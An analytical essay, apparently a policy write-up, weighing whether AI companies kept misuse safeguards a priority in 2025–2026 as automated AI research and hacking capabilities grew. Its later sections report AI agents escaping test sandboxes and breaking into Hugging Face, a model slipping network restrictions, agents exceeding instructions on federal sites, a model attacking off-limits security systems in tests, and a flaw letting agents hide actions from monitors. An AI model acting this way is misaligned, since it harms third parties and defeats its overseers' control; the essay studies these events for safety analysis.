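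Neither ease of testing nor severity alone decided whether a company set a formal threshold for a risk, and hacking is the clearest example. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a practice system, and experts can estimate how long a person would need to do the same. Anthropic ran dozens of such challenges on Opus 4, which solved 12 of the 15 that involved attacking websites. The company also described the attackers in detail and estimated the direct cost of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. It had nearly everything it needed for a formal threshold, but its policy set none, on the grounds that hacking called for ongoing assessment, whereas OpenAI set one for the same risk.

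Persuasion could also be tested. Hong and colleagues cite political persuasion as a subject where randomized trials of AI had already been informative, and such trials need no laboratory or secret information. OpenAI still judged persuasion not severe enough for its framework, and argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It instead handled persuasion through its rules against political campaigning and its investigations of propaganda networks. These measures can continue for years without any test result that would oblige OpenAI to do more.

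Five cases, each open to argument, can't support a firm rule. But ease of testing poorly predicts which risks came closest to binding safeguards, because hacking and persuasion were both easier to test than biology and were further from such safeguards at one company or the other. Ease of blocking predicts this better, since hacking and persuasion are both hard to filter. Severity predicts it about as well as ease of blocking, and also explains why chemistry came second to biology.

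OpenAI's framework suggests why the two explanations are so hard to separate. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk therefore has to be both severe and measurable. OpenAI judged that AI self-improvement met all five criteria, so it did not exclude automated AI research for being untestable.

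### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much we can learn from the safeguards of 2025. Suppose three explanations of how a company treated misuse seem equally likely at first. The company then activates strict biological safeguards. Suppose the chance of that was 0.9 if misuse had kept its priority, 0.8 if misuse was merely easier to deal with, and 0.1 if the company had abandoned work on misuse.

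To get the new probabilities, Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of activation under that explanation, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of activation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse kept its priority | 33% | 0.9 | 50% |
| Misuse was merely easier | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |
| The company abandoned misuse | 33% | 0.1 | 6% |

The activation of safeguards is strong evidence against abandonment, because it was nine times as likely if misuse had kept its priority as if misuse had been abandoned. It barely separates the first two explanations, because its probability is 0.9 under one and 0.8 under the other, a ratio of only 1.125. More activations wouldn't help much, because once a company has built its classifiers, adding them to the next model takes little extra work and is likely under either explanation.

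Telling the first two explanations apart requires evidence of an act that a company would probably take if misuse were a priority and probably wouldn't take if misuse were only convenient. One such act would be much stronger evidence than a long list of activations. Suppose the chances of the act were 0.6 if misuse were a priority and 0.2 if it were only convenient. Seeing it would change the odds in favor of priority from 9:8 to 27:8, making priority about 77% likely if those are the only two explanations left.

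### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 without proof that the model needed it, which is some evidence that misuse was a priority and not only easier to test and block. The uplift in the planning trial was below the limit Anthropic had set in advance, and its only laboratory study had found no uplift, so a company acting only on test results could have justified leaving the model under ordinary protections. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic also had practical and commercial reasons to start early. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-5 High is weaker evidence still, because the monitors had already been running on ChatGPT agent for three weeks.

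What companies gave up for safeguards also helps show whether they were worried about misuse or only found it easier to test and block. The computing and the refused requests were real sacrifices, but small enough that a company would accept them under either explanation. OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to postpone its open-weight model for further safety tests is stronger evidence. In autumn 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But the lab also aims to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines, a market that AI companies want to enter, so only part of that money counts as a sacrifice for safety.

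In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum and with Sentinel Bio. Paying for a difficult study is better evidence of concern about misuse than running easy tests, and a company interested only in convenient tests could have kept using question sets. Anthropic may also have had a self-interested motive, since a finding of no uplift would have given it grounds to drop an expensive safeguard. The trial by Hong and colleagues then found no significant difference on its main measure, but Anthropic's 2026 policy still committed the company to ASL-3 protections for models at its biological threshold.

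Hacking is hard to block, so it offers a further check on whether companies worked on misuse because it was convenient. Anthropic built classifiers for hacking after uncovering attacks in 2025, though its own framework did not require this work. If convenience had guided the companies, they would have left hacking to ordinary refusals and occasional bans. The attacks had embarrassed Anthropic in public, so concern about misuse was not its only motive.

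## Did misuse keep its place in 2026?

In 2025 automated AI research was still mostly a forecast, so a company could prioritize misuse without neglecting something already under way. In 2026 Anthropic reported that the automation had begun. If concern about automation was going to draw attention away from misuse, the shift should have been visible that year.

### How far automation had gone

Chan and colleagues cite a rise to 26% by August 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". It was under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is too high if those models overrate Claude's contribution.

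In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company judged that this had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

These findings are compatible because writing code is only part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of the code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

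A doubling matters because Anthropic's policy uses one as a threshold. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic would consider the threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled its pace and automation was a plausible main cause. The doubling must be measured against both the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research and the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect.

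If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI restored it, then AI would have doubled the speed of research. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because a steady trend may continue without accelerating. That suits a threshold meant to detect an intelligence explosion, but it also means that a company could automate much of its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic had already revised the definition in April, and it admitted in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

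### What the new RSP kept and what it dropped

Anthropic had similar trouble with biology. When it rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The laboratory trial with 153 novices had not settled the matter. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case.

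Anthropic's two other reasons for the rewrite were that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might not be able to build the safeguards needed at higher levels on its own. It cited a RAND report that calls RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the world's most capable hacking organizations, "currently not possible".

Version 3.0 of the RSP therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table compares Anthropic's own commitments in version 3.0 with those of 2025.

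| Risk | 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons made by people with basic training | ASL-3 before release | ASL-3 or better |
| Chemical or biological weapons made by expert teams | ASL-4 expected for help to state programmes, details to follow | Protections as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Same thresholds as biology | No threshold |
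| Hacking | No threshold | No threshold |
| AI that replaces a junior AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a case about misalignment | No threshold of its own, but a new one for sabotage by AI systems |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Protection against theft by states | Research into such protection, closer monitoring and outside review |

Anthropic kept its protections against novices almost unchanged. The threshold for known weapons, CB-1, is close to the old one, and Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which it had found it could run alone and at reasonable cost. Its firmest promise therefore covers protections it already knew how to provide, as a sceptic who thinks misuse was merely the easier problem would predict.

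The new policy is weaker on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In 2025 Anthropic expected the nearest equivalent threshold to require ASL-4. The new policy commits the company to nothing stronger than ASL-3, though it applies ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and adds work with policymakers on detecting such weapons early.

In May 2026 Anthropic also changed what counts as reaching CB-2. The February wording covered a model that could "significantly help" a team backed by experts. The new wording requires the model to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. A model that made the team's work much easier without replacing the specialist could have counted in February but would not count in June. The revision also lowered the amount of damage required, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to something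 comparable, which made the threshold easier to reach in that respect. Anthropic said the new wording better fits the threat it worries about. That may be true if rare expertise is the main obstacle, but the new wording gives less weight to a model that helps many reasonably skilled people a little.

The promise to delay changed as well. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

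"Highly capable" here refers to a model's ability to automate research, particularly AI research, not its ability to help make weapons. This is the policy's clearest sign that automated AI research has gained priority relative to misuse, because the ability to automate research now determines when the promise to delay applies. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because releasing a CB-1 model without ASL-3 protections would still break a commitment, and since April the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other situations.

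On the whole, the rewrite is poor evidence that automated AI research crowded out misuse. Anthropic loosened its most demanding commitments on both risks at once, mainly because it could not meet them alone.

### Hacking gets its own safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, the coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in hacking for the first time. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes the rating as a precaution taken without definitive evidence, much like the biological ratings of 2025. OpenAI also treated the model as High in biology, but found that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement. The new safeguards it brought were against misuse, although a coding agent might have been expected to raise concerns about AI research first.

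The security company Irregular tested the model independently. Its *Model Evaluation* found that the model was strong on well-defined tasks, such as explaining a vulnerability, but completed none of the longer attack scenarios in one of Irregular's benchmarks. These results support OpenAI's description of the rating as a precaution.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists several safeguards prompted by the High rating. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing passwords, and used classifiers to send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Rerouting is a sensible compromise, because an honest security tester whose request looks suspicious still gets an answer, though a worse one.

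Anthropic went further in April by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview. *AI #162*, a newsletter issue written before the release, quotes Peter Wildeford describing Mythos as a new tier above Opus, and notes that people working in cybersecurity were getting access first. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model that month. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing, its programme for this restricted access, to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. The RSP did not require Anthropic to withhold its strongest model from most customers, and doing so was a real sacrifice.

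### A threshold that a company said it had crossed

On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, in hacking. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had. This was the first of these ratings to state that a model had actually crossed a threshold, since the biological ratings of 2025 and the hacking rating of February had all been precautionary.

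A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

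Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This evidence is much more direct than a written plan for making a virus, because testers can run an attack on a browser and see whether it works. OpenAI did the testing itself, though later results had some outside confirmation. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model that it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classified as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

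Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provided a further barrier beyond the model's own refusals. OpenAI also refused a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

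A Critical rating also meant OpenAI needed safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. The company therefore had to consider what Astra might do inside OpenAI, as well as what a criminal might do with it.

### Break-ins without a criminal

By then, models acting on their own had become a real danger. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking had escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says the agents escaped through a software flaw. They were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected them to stay inside. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers also escaped test environments that summer, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay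 for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The Hugging Face break-in was not misuse, because nobody was using the agents to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack practice targets, but the agents attacked a real company. In the GTG-1002 spying campaign of 2025, people chose the victims and approved the important steps. The technical work was similar in both cases, and a victim might need the same repairs, but the AI company needs different safeguards. Banning an account can stop a spy but does nothing about an agent in the company's own test. Better isolation would contain that agent, but it wouldn't stop a spy, who is a customer working outside the test sandbox.

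Some safeguards do work against both. OpenAI tested the safeguards it had been using in its products in July and believes they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That is the company's own judgement after the fact, but it's plausible, because a monitor may be able to detect an attack in progress regardless of who intended it.

OpenAI also adapted the hardest tasks from the original hacking test to see whether a model would solve its assigned problem honestly or try to break into the surrounding security systems, which were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, although a model that behaves well in a simulation may not behave well elsewhere. OpenAI published the result on 1 September. On 20 September, one of its research models got past the network restrictions in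 its training environment and reached the internet.

OpenAI responded partly by having teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that attackers could exploit to run their own code on other people's systems, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Brotli released corrected versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw, so an effort to contain OpenAI's own models also removed an opening for criminals.

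### What caused each pause

Several of the pauses of 2026 involved the same companies and the same skill at hacking, so sorting them by cause gives a better idea of where misuse stood than treating them as one group.

| 2026 | What stopped | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| June | US government shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Misuse through a jailbreak |
| July–August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest run until 28 August | Agents acting without authorization |
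| August | OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Astra's hacking ability |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents acting without authorization |
| November | Anthropic delayed a general release | Misuse classifiers |
| November | Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a model | Monitoring and control of the model |

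The AI commentator thezvi recounts in *AI #173* that the White House used export controls to impose the June shutdown after Amazon told officials about a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down, but officials complained that he had not taken the problem seriously enough. On this account, the government treated misuse as more urgent than Anthropic did.

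OpenAI announced the August halt on Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The halt was a response to a dangerous ability and came before anyone had misused Astra or the model had misbehaved. OpenAI stressed that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The new controls included stronger encryption to protect the model's weights against theft, and monitoring of its reasoning for signs of misalignment.

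OpenAI's two-week training pause had a different cause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI wrote that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and held back its largest training run for longer while it gathered evidence of alignment.

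Early coverage linked the September pause to other incidents. Condon (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. One agent had posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI later gave the research model's escape as the cause, and unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) dates the start of the pause to the day of that escape. Under both explanations, the pause was a response to agents exceeding their authority rather than to misuse.

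OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its most capable models cut off from the internet. The Straits Times also reported on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

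All the training pauses therefore concerned agents or the security of development, and none was mainly about malicious customers. That doesn't make misuse a lower priority, because customers can't misuse a model until they have access to it, and a developer can deal with that danger by delaying the release. A model can break out of a sandbox during training, however, which may require a developer to stop training.

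In an essay that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back new models in November because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The delay was for six weeks, and he was prepared to extend it in January. Separately, Anthropic limited its employees' use of a model while it improved monitoring and controls.

Anthropic's decision to hold back a finished model is the best evidence from 2026 that it still treated misuse as a priority, since holding back a model costs sales. The cost was higher because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports.

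The delay is imperfect evidence that misuse kept its place. Anthropic was also worried that the model might take unauthorized actions, so it might have delayed the release even with excellent classifiers. It also had a political use for the delay. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses that day when they called for tighter regulation. Still, Amodei could have made that argument by citing unauthorized actions alone, but he chose to mention the classifiers too.

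### Where misuse and loss of control merged

By the end of 2026 the work against malicious hackers and the work against uncontrolled agents overlapped so much that it would have been hard to budget for them separately. OpenAI's Critical rating required safeguards against both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organizes safety work by stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains the model during research, tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour during internal use, and protects against "misuse and misalignment" together when outside customers use it.

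Misuse is named only at the last of these stages. If companies use their strongest models internally for longer before releasing them, a larger share of their safety work will concern misalignment, even if they do as much about misuse as before. Exame and unwire.hk describe an Axios report from November in which staff at Anthropic and OpenAI discussed keeping some future models inside the companies permanently. Misuse of those models by the public would largely stop being a problem, but theft and misuse by insiders would still be possible. Misalignment would also remain, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk. Doing less work on misuse by customers would then be a reasonable response to a smaller danger.

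Biology did not merge in the same way. Classifiers that screen customers' questions about pathogens and sandboxes that keep agents from breaking into websites cannot replace each other. Biological misuse still needed its own specialists, and Anthropic continued to include them. CyberScoop lists SecureBio, METR and the consultancy Accenture among the outside evaluators to whom Anthropic gave "employee-like access" in November. Anthropic's proposal for US legislation also includes spending to help society withstand biological and cyber attacks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

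Misuse therefore kept its place in 2026, and preventing hacking became a higher priority, with new ratings, restricted releases and at least one costly delay. Misuse became a lower priority in the RSP's plans for expert-made biological weapons and for nuclear and radiological weapons. Its share of all safety work may also have fallen, because OpenAI and Anthropic put so much new effort into containing and monitoring their own agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, for example, has more than 60 pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Neither company published the staffing or spending figures needed to tell whether misuse's share fell.

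If the share did fall, automated AI research was probably not the main cause. The incidents that halted training were break-ins and escapes, which would have alarmed the companies even if no model had helped with research. Anthropic did take one step directly aimed at automated AI research. In November, it announced an experiment in which it waits two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones. It also announced then that it was holding back a release to improve its misuse classifiers.
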